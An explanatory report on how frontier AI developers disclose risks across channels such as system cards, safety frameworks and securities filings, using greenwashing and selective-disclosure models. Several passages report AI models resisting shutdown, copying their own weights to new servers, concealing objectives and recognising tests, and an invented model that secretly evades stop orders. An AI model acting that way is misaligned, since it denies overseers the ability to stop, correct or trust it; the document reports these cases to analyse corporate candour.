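# Corporate communication about AI risks and selective disclosure

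## What do AI companies publish about risk, and for whom?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) write a great deal about the harm it could do. They publish test results and safety policies, their executives give interviews and testify before legislatures, and a company that wants to sell shares to the public must warn investors about what could go wrong. Most of this writing comes from a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outsiders learn about the risks of these models largely from the developers, whose disclosures can affect their own revenue, reputation and future regulation. Critics have therefore borrowed the terms "greenwashing" and "selective disclosure" from older debates about corporate conduct. Greenwashing is communication that makes a company's environmental record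 look better than it is. Selective disclosure is publishing only the favourable part of what one knows, which leaves a misleading overall impression.

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 safety-related documents from three chatbot makers. They argue that, without binding global rules, policymakers, researchers and the public often use such documents as a working definition of safe AI. In their reading, the companies spread responsibility across themselves, users and governments and leave it unclear who answers for a failure. The study interprets the documents' language and does not test whether the companies' claims are true.

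### The channels

A system card, or model card, is the report that a developer publishes with a new model on its tests, risks and safeguards. It usually covers the dangerous abilities the developer tested for, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, how the model scored, and why the company thought release acceptable. Companies long published these cards voluntarily, but in September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which made some reporting mandatory. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). Under the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer whose model took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train must publish a transparency report by the time of release,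 and a system card counts as one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Because the act requires summaries, the developer still chooses much of the detail.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Most frameworks use thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a version of OpenAI's framework in which a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI required safeguards before releasing such a model. At the "Critical" threshold, where a model could, for instance, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI also required safeguards during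 development.

Companies began to publish safety frameworks in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to METR, the research organisation that had proposed the idea in 2023. All twelve frameworks described safeguards for released models, nine set capability thresholds, and eight named conditions under which the company would halt development. All twelve also provided for later changes, so anyone who wants to hold a company to a promise has to check which version contained it.

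AI companies use essays and blog posts, which no regulator requires, to make broader arguments about what the technology will do to the world and why they build it despite the danger. Interviews are less formal still, and an executive may offer a personal estimate in one. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. It is often hard to tell whether such an estimate is the company's or the speaker's own.

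When executives testify, legislators can ask them follow-up questions. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Congress in 2023 that the benefits of the company's tools so far "vastly outweigh the risks" (quoted by De and colleagues), and in the same appearance he urged Congress to regulate AI. Lobbying submissions deal with the wording of particular bills and rules, and have far fewer readers. Agencies often publish the written comments they receive. What a lobbyist argues in a private meeting usually stays private, because US law requires lobbyists to report their clients, subjects and spending, but not their arguments.

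Companies write product pages for people who may buy or use the model. On these pages, safety tends to mean a dependable assistant that follows instructions, protects data and refuses harmful requests.

Securities filings are for investors. Before a company first sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) tells readers to consider the "Risk Factors" before buying shares, and states that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. Length is weak evidence of candour, though, because companies going public commonly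 list a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

A risk factor is something that could hurt the company or its shareholders. Harm to everyone else appears mainly as a cause of lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. Chakravorti (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic told everyone else little about the risks they bear. That is a fair complaint about public disclosure, but the form exists to protect people who buy shares.

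The table compares the channels under United States law. It lists the usual authors, since practice differs between companies. In every channel, SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that breaks the rule risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

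| Channel | Main audience | Usual author | Voluntary or required | What a false statement can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Researchers, regulators, journalists, business customers | Safety and research staff, with legal review | Required in California for new frontier models | SB 53 penalty; loss of trust among researchers |
| Safety framework | Regulators, researchers, other developers | Safety and policy staff, with executive approval | Required in California for large developers | SB 53 penalty, which also covers failure to follow the framework |
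| Essays and blog posts | Public, policymakers, possible recruits | Executives, researchers, communications staff | Voluntary | Mostly reputation; SB 53 penalty where the subject is catastrophic risk |
| Executives' interviews | Public, customers, investors | The executive, with communications staff | Voluntary | Mostly reputation; fraud claims if the statement deceives investors |
| Testimony | Legislators | The executive, with policy staff and lawyers | Usually by invitation; committees can compel it | Prosecution for knowingly false statements, with possible prison |
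| Lobbying submissions | Officials and legislative staff | Policy staff and outside lobbyists | Voluntary, though lobbyists must register | Loss of access; prosecution for some knowing falsehoods to government |
| Product pages | Customers and users | Marketing and product staff | Voluntary | Action by consumer-protection authorities; customer lawsuits |
| Securities filings | Investors | Executives, finance staff, lawyers | Required for a public sale of shares | Investor lawsuits, SEC penalties, prosecution for wilful fraud |

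Governments asked for some variation between these channels. When British officials pressed companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) suggested that developers share different information with governments, other developers, independent third parties and the public. Two accounts of the same model may therefore differ for good reasons. The difference matters when it would mislead readers of one account about something the other reveals.

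### The vocabulary of risk

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The danger is that such ability would weaken human oversight. If a superintelligent system redesigned a national power grid in steps that no engineer could follow, the operators would have to accept or reject the plan without being able to check it, and they could miss a hidden fault.

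Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or damage to civilisation, and writers call it existential when it includes human extinction. For example, a model could give a small group expert help in making and releasing a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

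California law sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, through assistance with weapons, certain crimes committed without human supervision, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. A system card written for SB 53 may therefore use "catastrophic" for an accident that seriously injures 51 people, while Anthropic wrote in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Readers comparing documents have to check what each one means by the word.

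Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach the spot instead of the coin, since the two had always been together in training. CBS News reported that Anthropic gave its investors more serious examples, including models that resist shutdown or gain access to third parties' systems.

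Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions differ on how hard the loss must be to reverse. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues add that there must be "no clear path to regaining control". An agent would meet both definitions if it copied itself to rented servers and kept working, beyond anyone's reach, after its developer switched off the original. In a laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In February 2026, the report by Bengio and colleagues described a large gap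 between that demonstration and robust persistence in the real world.

Misalignment and loss of control are distinct but easy to confuse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that much of the literature closely links them, although people could lose control in many other ways. In another case from Bengio and colleagues, a chatbot that threatened a user was misaligned, but its developer could still switch it off. Conversely, a system could escape oversight because a person deliberately instructed it to. A low rate of misaligned answers in a system card therefore doesn't show whether the developer could stop the model if necessary.

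### Why outsiders depend on company accounts

Anyone can question a public chatbot, but very few people outside the company can see its training data, internal test results or logs of its activity in customers' systems. Bengio and colleagues write that developers know which safety problems arose during development but don't disclose much of that information. The developer also runs most of the tests and decides which outsiders may repeat them. External testing teams find things that company staff miss, but they often have limited access.

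Outsiders cannot check companies' findings by replicating them, as scientists usually would, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Leading companies also use more capable systems internally than those they sell, so an outsider may be studying an older model while the company is mainly worried about the next one. Incident records are also hard to obtain. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the public is to receive an anonymized annual summary.

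Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. Publishing everything would give a company's methods to competitors and might help people attack its models. But nondisclosure can also conceal bad practice, as Bengio and colleagues observe about training data. Outsiders cannot tell which of these explains a company's silence.

Even a developer that reports its test results honestly can be wrong about its model. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after release. In a passage that Nolan quotes, Anthropic told investors that its models had improved at concealing their objectives or behaviours, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result".

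### Belief, statement and conduct

A company's beliefs, statements and conduct can differ, and each needs its own evidence. Belief is the hardest to establish because people within a company disagree. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that concern about catastrophic or existential risk exists even "within our organization". Internal messages, sworn evidence and the accounts of former employees can show what particular people thought at a particular time. Statements leave a public record. Evidence of conduct includes whether the company ran the tests it had promised, delayed a release or paid for a safeguard.

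How much a company is to blame depends on what its staff believed and whether it did what it announced. If a company calls a model safe while the responsible staff think otherwise, it is deceiving people. If the staff share that confidence and the model then does harm, the company has made a mistake, perhaps a negligent one. A company may also sincerely announce a safeguard and then never build it. SB 53 makes roughly the same distinctions. Its good-faith exception protects honest and reasonable errors in statements, while a company's failure to comply with its own framework is a separate violation.

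The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% gives that reading some support. But a prospectus represents a whole company and lawyers review it, and either fact could explain the milder language without any change of belief. An observer may also take the sale of shares as a sign that the founders do not believe their own warnings, though Mint reports that Anthropic presents the offering as a step towards reducing the risks.

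An invented example shows how much can change through wording alone. A fictional developer, Northfield, gives its fictional model, Harbor, 200 simulated office tasks and orders it to stop halfway through each. In 14 tasks the model carries on and hides that it is doing so. Northfield retrains the model and repeats the test, and the number falls to 2. The company then describes the result in three places:

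- **System card (invented):** "Before additional training, the model evaded a stop order in 14 of 200 simulated tasks (7%); afterwards, in 2 of 200 (1%). In some runs it remarked that it might be in a test, so the rate in real use may be higher."
- **Prospectus (invented):** "Our models may fail to follow instructions, including instructions to stop, which could harm our reputation and adversely affect our business."
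- **Product page (invented):** "You stay in charge. Harbor stopped when told to in 99% of tests."

The investor learns that something might happen and could cost money, but not that it has already happened in Northfield's own laboratory. The customer gets a correct percentage for the final round of testing, but isn't told about the first round or the doubt about whether the result holds in real use. A reader of the system card can also calculate from its counts that 2 failures in 200 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), even if the model behaves in an office exactly as it did in the test.

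## What are greenwashing and selective disclosure, and what are their AI versions?

The invented Northfield product page gave customers a correct percentage but still misled them. Environmentalists have complained about this kind of advertising for decades. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) dates the word "greenwashing" to the 1980s. Jay Westerveld coined it when writing about hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels to save the environment. Reusing towels also cut the hotels' laundry costs, and Westerveld concluded that profit was often the real aim.

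The towel signs are a mild case. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, guessed that they do a little good on balance and that some people who put them up sincerely care. Advertising by the oil company Chevron is a stronger example. The company owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California and, by Scholl's account, spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist, but warned that the spending claim came from a book critical of big corporations and could be misleading.

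The butterflies exist and hotels do save water, but critics object that companies present such small good deeds as if they were typical of the whole business.

### From disinformation to selective disclosure

The *Concise Oxford English Dictionary* defined greenwash as "disinformation" that an organisation spreads in order to look environmentally responsible. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, rejected the word "disinformation" because it implies deliberate falsehood, and activists mostly complained about true statements taken out of context. One of their examples is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which cited its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress. The company had installed the equipment on 3 of its 26 ships. Those three sailed in Alaska, where the law set the strictest standards in the industry.

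Lyon and Maxwell defined greenwash as selective disclosure. A company greenwashes when it publishes positive information about its environmental or social performance without fully disclosing the negative information, to create an overly positive image. They also built an economic model of when companies would do this.

American electricity companies provide a clear example of selective disclosure. A voluntary programme run by the US Department of Energy let companies report their greenhouse gas emissions either for the whole business or only for individual projects. Participating utilities reported reductions for 1995 to 2003, while their actual emissions rose. Utilities outside the programme cut their emissions over the same period. The participants broke no law, because the rules let them report successful projects and leave out their total emissions.

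Consumer products show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In 2007 the marketing firm TerraChoice examined 1,018 products with environmental claims and judged that all but one made false or potentially misleading claims. The most common fault, found in 57% of the products, was the "hidden tradeoff", such as calling paper green because of its recycled content while ignoring the energy and water used to make it. TerraChoice noted that such claims are usually true. Its 2009 follow-up found at least one fault in 98% of 2,219 products, so the standard is of limited use for telling serious offenders from ordinary advertisers.

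*The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) classifies companies by their environmental performance and by what they say about it, and calls poor performers "brown".

| | Poor environmental performance | Good environmental performance |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive communication** | Greenwashing firm | Vocal green firm |
| **No communication** | Silent brown firm | Silent green firm |

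A company can become a greenwasher in two ways. A silent brown firm can start to advertise, or a vocal green firm can let its environmental performance slip while its advertising stays the same. Delmas and Burbano focused on the decision to advertise because a company can change its communication much faster than its factories.

They also distinguished claims about a company from claims about a product. General Electric's "Ecomagination" campaign promoted the company's environmental work while the company lobbied against new clean-air requirements. LG Electronics sold refrigerators under Energy Star, a US government-backed efficiency label, although ten models had wrong energy figures and did not qualify.

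A company can be greenwashing under one of these definitions and not under the other. Suppose a manufacturer with a good overall record advertises that record and hides one serious chemical spill. It is a vocal green firm in Delmas and Burbano's grid, but it is greenwashing by Lyon and Maxwell's definition. Now suppose a heavy polluter advertises its one clean product and prints its full emissions beside the advertisement. It is a greenwasher in the grid, but would hardly count as one under Lyon and Maxwell's definition.

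Lyon and Maxwell's definition is easier to apply to AI companies than the grid, which requires deciding whether a developer's overall safety performance is good or poor. Experts disagree about that. Under Lyon and Maxwell's definition, one needs to know only what the company published and what else it knew on the same subject, which is a question of fact, although the answer can be hard to discover.

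### Strategic silence

The opposite practice, strategic silence, means saying little about a subject to avoid scrutiny. In environmental matters it is called greenhushing. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau et al., 2025), a survey of software methods for finding misleading climate claims, explains greenhushing as a response to tighter regulation and to the damage an accusation of greenwashing can do.

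Silence can be a sensible choice even for a company with a good record. Lyon and Maxwell observe that activists react more angrily to companies that claim virtue and fall short than to companies that never claimed it. Activists at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg gave the oil company BP a mock award for its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign, which highlighted renewable energy and left out BP's large oil exploration efforts. Exxon, for years one of the loudest corporate sceptics about climate change, attracted less attention. Managers interviewed for another study worried that the public would see any promotion of their good works as self-serving, and many did little or none. A 2015 article by Kim and Lyon contrasts greenwash with "brownwash", or undue modesty.

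An AI developer could face the same choice. If it reports that its model sometimes evades a stop order, journalists may write about that model and ignore a rival developer that published nothing. The rival may have a safer model, a more dangerous one, or no test results. Its customers cannot tell which, but they can at least see that they lack information, whereas readers of a long, detailed but selective report may believe it is complete.

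### Measuring selective disclosure

The best-known attempt to put a number on the practice comes from Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, a working paper that they later published with Yanhua Zhou. They compared two ratios:

- **Absolute disclosure ratio:** the number of relevant environmental indicators that a company discloses, divided by the number it could have disclosed.
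- **Weighted disclosure ratio:** the estimated cost of the damage covered by the disclosed indicators, divided by the estimated cost of all the company's environmental damage.

The selective disclosure score is the absolute ratio minus the weighted ratio, and it ranges from nearly −1 to nearly 1. A positive score means the company disclosed its less harmful effects more fully than its worst ones.

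In the paper's illustration, a railway company produces 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. Those 22 account for only 51% of the damage, so the company's score is 0.81 minus 0.51, or 0.30. In a more extreme case, a company discloses 99 of 100 indicators, but the missing one represents 10,000 times as much damage as each of the others. The disclosed indicators cover only about 1% of the damage, so the score is 0.98.

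Marquis and Toffel bought their data from Trucost, a firm that estimates companies' environmental impact. Trucost divided each company's revenue among 464 industries and used public pollution registers and economic models to estimate what a business of that kind and size would emit and consume. It then multiplied each quantity by a cost from academic research, such as $31 for a ton of greenhouse gas. Disclosure counted only if it gave a worldwide quantity, so a company that admitted to releasing arsenic without saying how much got no credit.

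The sample covered 4,750 public companies with headquarters in 45 countries, from 2004 to 2007. The worst polluters were less selective in what they disclosed than cleaner companies. A company whose environmental performance was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) worse scored about 0.10 lower on selective disclosure, nearly half a standard deviation of that score. Companies with shares listed on foreign exchanges also scored lower.

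The paper attributes the result to scrutiny, since heavy polluters attract attention and risk more if they are caught hiding something. The link was stronger in countries with more environmental organisations per person and with better protection of civil liberties, which supports this explanation, although neither factor had a detectable effect of its own across all companies. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) suggests that reporting programmes could use such findings to adjust what they ask of companies in different settings.

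Part of the result may have a less flattering explanation. Greenhouse gases cause most of the damage from making steel or cement, so a steelmaker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions still gets a low score for selective disclosure. The study controlled for broad industry groups, which weakens this explanation but may not rule it out.

The measure also cannot detect strategic silence. A company that publishes nothing scores zero, the same as one that publishes everything. The average score in the sample was −0.10, so a silent company looks slightly more selective than average but much less so than the railway. Leaving out companies that disclosed nothing hardly changed the study's results.

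### An AI example

The same arithmetic works for safety tests. Suppose Northfield runs ten tests on Harbor and publishes eight results, on topics such as insulting language, privacy and wrong medical advice. It withholds the results on help with biological weapons and on evasion of human control. Suppose also that an outside panel assigns 35% of the total risk to the biological weapons test, 25% to the evasion test and 5% to each of the eight published tests.

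Northfield has disclosed 80% of its results by count and 40% by weight, a gap of 40 percentage points, or 0.40 on the scale that Marquis and Toffel used. The gap also equals the withheld tests' share of the weight minus their share of the count, here 60% minus 20%. It is therefore positive whenever the two withheld tests carry more than 20% of the risk.

Everything depends on who sets the weights, as a few more imaginary judges show.

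| Who sets the weights | Weight of the two withheld tests | Disclosed by count | Disclosed by weight | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside panel | 60% | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| Northfield, which treats all tests as equal | 20% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Consumer group concerned with everyday harm | 4% | 80% | 96% | −16 |
| Researcher concerned with human extinction | 95% | 80% | 5% | 75 |

Northfield's conduct is the same in every row. The consumer group would call it more open than the bare count suggests, while the researcher would say it had hidden nearly everything important. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about how likely and how bad the various harms are, and there is no agreed way to weight the harms that would settle the disagreement.

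A company can also manipulate the count. Northfield could split its test of insulting language into eleven tests, each in a different language, and announce that it had published 18 of 20 results. That is 90%, but it would reveal nothing more about the greatest risks. Trucost avoided this problem by drawing up the list of relevant pollutants itself. An AI developer usually chooses its own tests and can decline to run one. If Northfield had never tested whether Harbor evades control, it could truthfully say that it had published eight of nine results.

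A large gap doesn't prove that Northfield is hiding bad news. The withheld results may be reassuring, or the details of the biological test may be too useful to an attacker to publish. Northfield could partly address the suspicion by saying that it ran the tests and showing the full results to an independent evaluator.

### Ethics washing, AI washing and safetywashing

Writers on AI have coined several terms modeled on "greenwashing" and often use them loosely. The terms differ in what the company exaggerates.

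Ethics washing is when a company exaggerates its commitment to ethical principles. Elsayed's example is a company that publishes a pledge on AI ethics without a policy, a governing board or audits to enforce it. A company can also choose whichever guidelines are easiest to follow, or publicize ethics work that has no influence on its products. Elsayed treats ethics washing as a form of AI washing, but the two are better kept separate because a company can mislead people about its ethics while describing its technology accurately.

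Companies engage in AI washing when they overstate a product's use of AI or what its AI can do. In Elsayed's examples, a company relabels software that follows fixed rules as "AI-powered", or advertises a service as fully autonomous when people do part of the work. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) cites an estimate by Li (2025) of how common AI washing may be. Li compared what American public companies said about AI with signs of investment in it, such as research spending and patents, and found that the gap exceeded a set threshold in about 10.8% of the quarterly observations. This evidence is indirect, because a company that buys good AI from a supplier may say a lot about it without having any patents. Regulators have begun to act against AI washing under existing rules on false statements.

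Safetywashing means presenting work, products or a company as contributing more to AI safety than they do. Scholl proposed the term in 2022 to describe people misleadingly portraying themselves or their projects as friendlier to alignment than they are. A reader replied that people working on AI ethics already knew the word in 2018. Scholl's example was a new company that planned to train AI to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl suspected that the project would make AI more dangerous, but had not spoken to anyone at the company and acknowledged possibly having missed something.

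A company can safetywash without saying anything false. For example, it might set up a safety team and feature it in the press but give it no power over releases, or it might define safety as whatever it already does well. Researchers have since extended the term to safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) whose scores mostly track a model's general capability.

Northfield could do all three. Selling an "AI scheduler" that was really a team of clerks would be AI washing. Publishing a fairness charter that no employee had to follow would be ethics washing, and describing a project to make Harbor work faster as safety research would be safetywashing. Frontier developers build powerful AI, so the cruder forms of AI washing seldom apply to them. Critics more often accuse them of safetywashing or of selective disclosure about risks.

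People disagree about what counts as safetywashing. Some people who worry about extinction regard work on biased or offensive chatbots as a distraction when a company presents it as "AI safety". Others reply that a developer who wants to prevent great harm later should prevent smaller harm now. Some researchers also think the argument that AI could cause extinction is weak and that nearer dangers are more urgent. Someone who holds that view and works on bias isn't safetywashing, because they are doing what they believe makes AI safer. Critics can avoid much of this disagreement by naming the danger they mean, such as extinction or discrimination.

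### Where the environmental analogy holds and where it fails

The comparison holds best for the imbalance of information. Customers can't inspect an AI developer's test results, just as shoppers can't check a factory's emissions. The harm can also fall on people who never bought the product. Lyon and Maxwell argue that this distinguishes greenwash from ordinary exaggeration in advertising, which mostly harms the buyer. Their point applies even more strongly to a risk of mass death from AI.

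Safety claims, like environmental claims, can depend on conditions that the advertiser leaves out. In 2009 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, charged the retailer Kmart over disposable plates labelled "biodegradable". The plates may have broken down in compost, but most customers' rubbish went to landfills and incinerators, where the plates would not break down in a reasonably short time. Delmas and Burbano use the case to show how unsure companies were of the rules, since the FTC conceded that even fruit or vegetables might fail the same standard. Calling an AI model "safe" would raise a similar problem if the model behaved well in a laboratory but badly in an office.

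The comparison with greenwashing is much weaker when it comes to measurement. Engineers can measure the gas that leaves a chimney, and a regulator can compare the reading with the company's report. Nobody can directly measure the chance that a future AI system will cause a catastrophe. Test results describe what a model did under certain conditions, and estimating the probability of disaster from them requires assumptions that experts do not share. If one executive puts the danger at 10% and another at 1%, no measurement can show which of them is understating it.

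This contrast is easy to overstate, because Trucost measured few emissions directly and economists disagree about the carbon price it estimated. Calamai and colleagues also reviewed 61 studies of greenwashing and found that no dataset of verified cases exists, so most of the software they examined looks for indirect signs such as vague promises or a very positive tone. They report that Australia's competition regulator found misleading environmental claims at 57% of 247 businesses in 2022, and that an international network of consumer agencies found them on 40% of about 500 websites in 2020. These were quick checks, and a court might not agree with every finding.

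Environmental researchers generally agree on which changes are improvements. Less arsenic in a river, for example, is better, other things being equal. AI researchers disagree about whether some major decisions improve safety at all. Releasing a model's weights lets outsiders study it for faults, but it also lets criminals remove its safeguards. A company that advertises such a release as a contribution to safety may be safetywashing, or it may simply have taken a side in an unresolved debate.

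The analogy also breaks down when AI companies advertise the danger of their own products, because greenwashing makes harm look smaller than it is. Delmas and Burbano assumed that no company would actively publicise its own bad performance, so communication in their grid ranges only from silence to praise. But Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology may pose existential risks to humanity, and executives of several developers have given similar warnings in public. The grid would need another row for such companies.

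A company in that row could still disclose selectively. It might speak often about superintelligence, a future risk that involves the whole industry, while saying little about a fault in the model it sells today. It might also describe the danger frankly but leave out evidence that its own safeguards are weak. A reader should therefore compare statements about the same risk, rather than treat every warning as a sign of candour or every reassurance as one of concealment.

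### Does it have to be deliberate?

Authors differ on whether greenwashing requires an intention to deceive. Calamai and colleagues quote the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which defines it as misleading the public by "falsely representing" someone or something as environmentally responsible. They take this to imply a deliberate act, but add that many cases come from errors by companies that sincerely want to show their efforts. Hot or Cool's *Greenwashing* defines the practice as "selective or deceptive communication", which allows for cases without deceit. Delmas and Burbano define it by two observable facts, poor performance and positive communication, regardless of what managers intended. Wen and Guo make deliberate misrepresentation part of their definition of AI washing.

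A practical reason to leave intent out of the definition is that intent is hard to prove. Marquis and Toffel admit that they cannot determine motives from their data and that some selective disclosure may happen because managers were not paying attention. If critics had to prove a plan to deceive, they could seldom use the term, even though readers would be just as misled.

Most people hear "greenwashing" and "safetywashing" as charges of dishonesty. A critic who uses these terms for every incomplete report will unfairly accuse some honest people, and companies may conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

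Using different words for the effect and the motive can meet both concerns. "Selective disclosure" can describe the effect, whatever the reason for the omission. A charge of deception then needs evidence that someone knew about the omission and wanted it. Northfield should correct its product page even if its marketing staff had never heard of Harbor's first round of tests. If they had removed the result because it would hurt sales, customers would also have reason to distrust whatever else the company told them.

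## Why would a company disclose only part of what it knows?

A company that leaves out a bad result risks customers noticing the gap and assuming the worst. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently proved that under certain conditions this suspicion forces companies to publish everything, including bad news. Economists call this the unravelling result. Companies do withhold information, so some of the conditions must fail in practice, and each failure gives a company a different reason to do so.

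### How silence unravels

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who knows several facts about his product and earns more when the buyer orders more. He can conceal any fact but cannot misreport one, perhaps because the buyer can check it in a demonstration. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything he withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by reporting everything.

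In a hypothetical market, four AI developers have each tested their model for safety, and the models scored 90, 40, 25 and 15 out of 100. Customers know these four scores but not which developer has which, and they can check any score that a developer publishes. If a developer doesn't publish its score, they assume it is the average of the unpublished scores.

| Scores of the silent developers | Credit for staying silent | Who gains by publishing |
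|---|---|---|
| 90, 40, 25, 15 | 42.5 | The developer with 90 |
| 40, 25, 15 | 26.7 | The developer with 40 |
| 25, 15 | 20 | The developer with 25 |
| 15 | 15 | Nobody |

The developer with a score of 40 is content to stay silent at first, because customers assume its score is slightly higher. Once the best developer publishes its score, the average among the silent developers falls, and customers start to assume the developer's score is lower than 40. By the end only the worst developer is silent, and customers can work out its score anyway.

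In *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides, Jiang (2025) gives the general argument for companies whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Silence is worth 1/2 at first, then 1/4, then 1/8, as the more valuable companies publish. If the process stopped at some threshold, with every company below it silent, a company at the threshold would have to be indifferent between publishing, which earns it the threshold value, and silence, which earns it the average value of the companies below. That average is lower than the threshold unless the threshold is zero, so the process can stop only at zero.

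The proof only works if disclosures are truthful. Jiang contrasts truthful disclosure with "cheap talk", in which a manager can say anything without penalty. AI safety results fall somewhere between the two, because companies can be punished for some false statements but outsiders can rarely repeat the tests. If customers could not check a claimed score of 90, the developer that scored 15 could claim it too, and the best developer would gain little by telling the truth.

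A company may also withhold information when people disagree about whether it is good news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses how silence can be the safer choice for companies that are unsure what their audience wants. An AI developer has this problem when a test shows that its model is very good at finding flaws in software. Security firms might buy the model for that reason, while a regulator might want to restrict it.

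### When disclosure costs something

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that full disclosure can fail if disclosing harms the company that does it, as Lyon and Maxwell note in their paper on greenwash. Suppose that publishing a score lowers each of the four developers' payoffs by 10 points, perhaps because rivals learn something useful from the report. The developer with 90 still publishes, because it gets 80 by publishing and 42.5 by staying silent. The developer with 40 also publishes, because 30 is better than 26.7. The developer with 25 stays silent, because it gets 20 that way and would get only 15 by publishing. The unravelling stops there, so customers cannot tell the two weakest developers apart.

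If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the threshold is twice the cost. A developer with score *t* gets *t* minus the cost by publishing and *t*/2 by staying silent, and these are equal when *t* is double the cost. At a cost of 15 points, every developer scoring below 30 stays silent, and at a cost of 50, all developers do.

Customers in this example know about the cost and take it into account. They judge the silent developers correctly on average but overrate the worst of them.

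### When nobody knows whether the company ran the test

Managers sometimes withhold information that would be inexpensive and harmless to reveal. Dye (1985) examined this puzzle in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, using earnings forecasts as an example. A forecast can move a company's share price without changing what the company will earn, yet managers are often reluctant to publish one. One explanation is that investors do not know whether a manager has the information, so they cannot tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

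Suppose that AI developers' safety levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that each developer has a test result with probability *p*. Publishing a result is free, and published results are truthful. Customers cannot see who ran the test, and a developer without a result cannot prove that it has none. Customers assume that each silent developer is as safe as the average silent developer.

An informed developer publishes if its safety is above some threshold *t*, so the silent developers are of two kinds:

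- Developers without a result make up a share 1 − *p* of all developers, and their average safety is 50.
- Developers that are hiding a result below *t* make up a share *p* × *t*/100, and their average safety is *t*/2.

The credit for silence is the average over both groups:

[(1 − *p*) × 50 + *p* × (*t*/100) × (*t*/2)] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p* × (*t*/100)]

A developer exactly at the threshold gains nothing by switching between publishing and silence, so this average must equal *t*. Writing *x* for *t*/100 and multiplying out gives

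*px*² + 2(1 − *p*)*x* − (1 − *p*) = 0,

and the positive solution is

*x* = √(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is 0.5, the square root is 0.707 and the threshold is 41.4. To check this, suppose there are 1,000 developers. Five hundred have no result and average 50, and about 207 are hiding results that average 20.7, so the two groups together average 41.4.

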